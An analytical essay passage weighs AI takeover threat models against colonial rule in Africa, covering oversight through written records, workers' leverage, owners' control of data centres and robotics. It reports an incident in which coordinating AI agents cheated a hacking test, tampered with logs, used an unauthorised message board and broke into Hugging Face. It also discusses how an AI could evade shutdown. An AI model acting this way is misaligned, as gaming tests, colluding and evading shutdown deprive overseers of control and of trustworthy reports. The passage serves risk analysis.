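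Copies of one AI system might also reduce a problem that the telegraph left unsolved. The Colonial Office could forbid a war against the Tiv, but it could not see how its officers were applying the order in a particular village. Copies would probably interpret an order in similar ways, so the centre would have less need to check. But they would also tend to make the same mistakes, and each would have information only from its own part of the work.

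The best evidence so far about coordination among AI agents comes from July 2026, when agents belonging to the company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents worked out a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, including by tampering with logs. About 1,200 agents took part from separate sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep each agent isolated, and they communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

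noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, nearly 60 each on average, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. This is strong evidence that agents can organise themselves through a channel nobody meant them to have. It is weaker evidence that copies act as one, since some 500 did not join and at least one refused because it judged the activity malicious. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, so we can learn little from the incident about how an AI would try to keep power.

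The investigation was also short. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, according to the opening of METR's report, reposted on the blog beSpacific (2026). According to the noze summary, 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. People who supervise AI agents through written records could therefore be in a worse position than Lugard, who relied on telegrams from Sokoto but could send an officer to check.

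### The people who run the machines

Data centres need technicians and guards, and they depend on the much larger workforces of power stations, grids and chip factories. These people could refuse to work, as the railway workers of French West Africa did in 1947, and their employer could not find enough trained replacements for them. A large data centre may employ only a few hundred people, who would be easier to replace than 17,000 railwaymen, but the engineers at a chip factory would be much harder to replace.

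Workers can refuse to serve a ruler only if they know whom they are serving. If an AI governed through human officials, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, its technicians could have the same employer and pay as before and might not know they were serving it. Workers who do know may still carry on. African clerks and drivers, including many who disliked colonial rule, kept the colonial railways running for decades because they needed the wages. Colonial governments' dependence on local staff made them vulnerable to strikes but did not stop them from keeping control for a long time.

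The colonial case is awkward for part of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Colonial governments needed Africans as porters, taxpayers and soldiers, yet took their land and, in southern German East Africa, starved them into submission. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies which relied on people have still done terrible things. They claim only that this reliance left people some influence and eventually caused systems that failed to meet basic needs to collapse. Railway workers had such influence because they could stop the trains together, but a village in the Matumbi Hills had much less, although the Germans also needed its labour.

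The comparison with oil states fits the colonies better. Northern Nigeria received an annual grant from the British Treasury, so its government did not depend entirely on revenue from its people. If AI profits paid for a whole government, citizens could no longer put pressure on it by withholding taxes. If machines also replaced its police and soldiers, the government would not need their obedience either.

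### Equipment that belongs to someone else

The colonial powers had factories, ships and treasuries that their African opponents could not reach, so Africans who defeated a colonial force still had to expect another one. The Mahdists tore up the railway south of Sarras, but they could not attack the workshops in England that later built Kitchener's engines. Britain withdrew from most of Sudan in 1885 and returned in 1896. The Herero could not stop German troops from arriving by sea.

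An AI would begin without any such base. Other people own the data centres and power stations, and governments can order the owners to shut them down. Kitchener would have been in the same position if he had needed to buy all his coal from the Khalifa. When rebels broke the line to an army, its officers could still plan while they waited for repairs, but an AI that loses electricity can plan only on machines elsewhere that still have power. For an AI with no human backers, this difference matters more than any of the similarities, and it means the colonial conquests make a takeover look more feasible than it would be.

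An owner will switch a system off only if someone notices a problem. OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face and could presumably have stopped them, but the agents worked together for days through a message board OpenAI had not authorised. Those agents were trying to cheat in a test. A system preparing to resist a shutdown might be much harder to detect.

Owners also have to be willing to accept the harm a shutdown causes. In French West Africa, merchants and farmers suffered when the trains stopped, which put pressure on the government to settle. If hospitals, banks and food distributors came to rely on an AI system, the people who turned it off would be hurt too. Competing companies and countries might also each wait for another to turn its system off first.

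The owners may also be on the AI's side. In the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, the leaders might already run the company that owns the data centres or command the army that guards them. An AI with such backers would be much closer to a colonial government's position, because its opponents would have to fight to reach the switch. Menelik delayed the railway to his capital for a similar reason. He did not want a foreign government to control it.

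### If machines did the physical work

Robots could change this comparison more than any improvement in software. If they could run power stations, repair grids and build chip factories, an AI would no longer need human staff and could have its own industrial base. No colonial government came close to such independence, since even the best-supplied ones relied on Africans to lay track and drive trains.

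Nearly all of the work would have to be automated before people lost their bargaining power. Like Kitchener's supply route, an industrial economy is limited by its weakest stage, and it has far more stages. If robots did 95 per cent of the work, the people who did the rest could still stop production, and they might have more bargaining power than before because so much would depend on so few of them. Building the mines and factories would also take years, and during that time the AI would still depend on equipment that people owned, much as Kitchener's builders could not safely finish the desert railway until Hunter had taken Abu Hamed.

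But an AI might not have to build any of this in secret. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, companies would automate their own factories because it was profitable, and governments would help them for fear of falling behind other countries. They quote Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, who sees a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually hand control of the Earth to AGI in a way that leads to human extinction. He thinks the most likely route is the automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people, and he puts most of the risk between 2030 and 2040. These are personal estimates, and the colonial record cannot confirm them because no colonial government had an economy that could run without its subjects.

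In the most extreme scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*, people cannot afford land and energy because AI systems use them more profitably, and the economy stops maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive. A break in supply would then harm people more than the AI systems. People might still be able to switch off a data centre, but if the same systems ran the farms and waterworks, doing so would cut off their own food and water.
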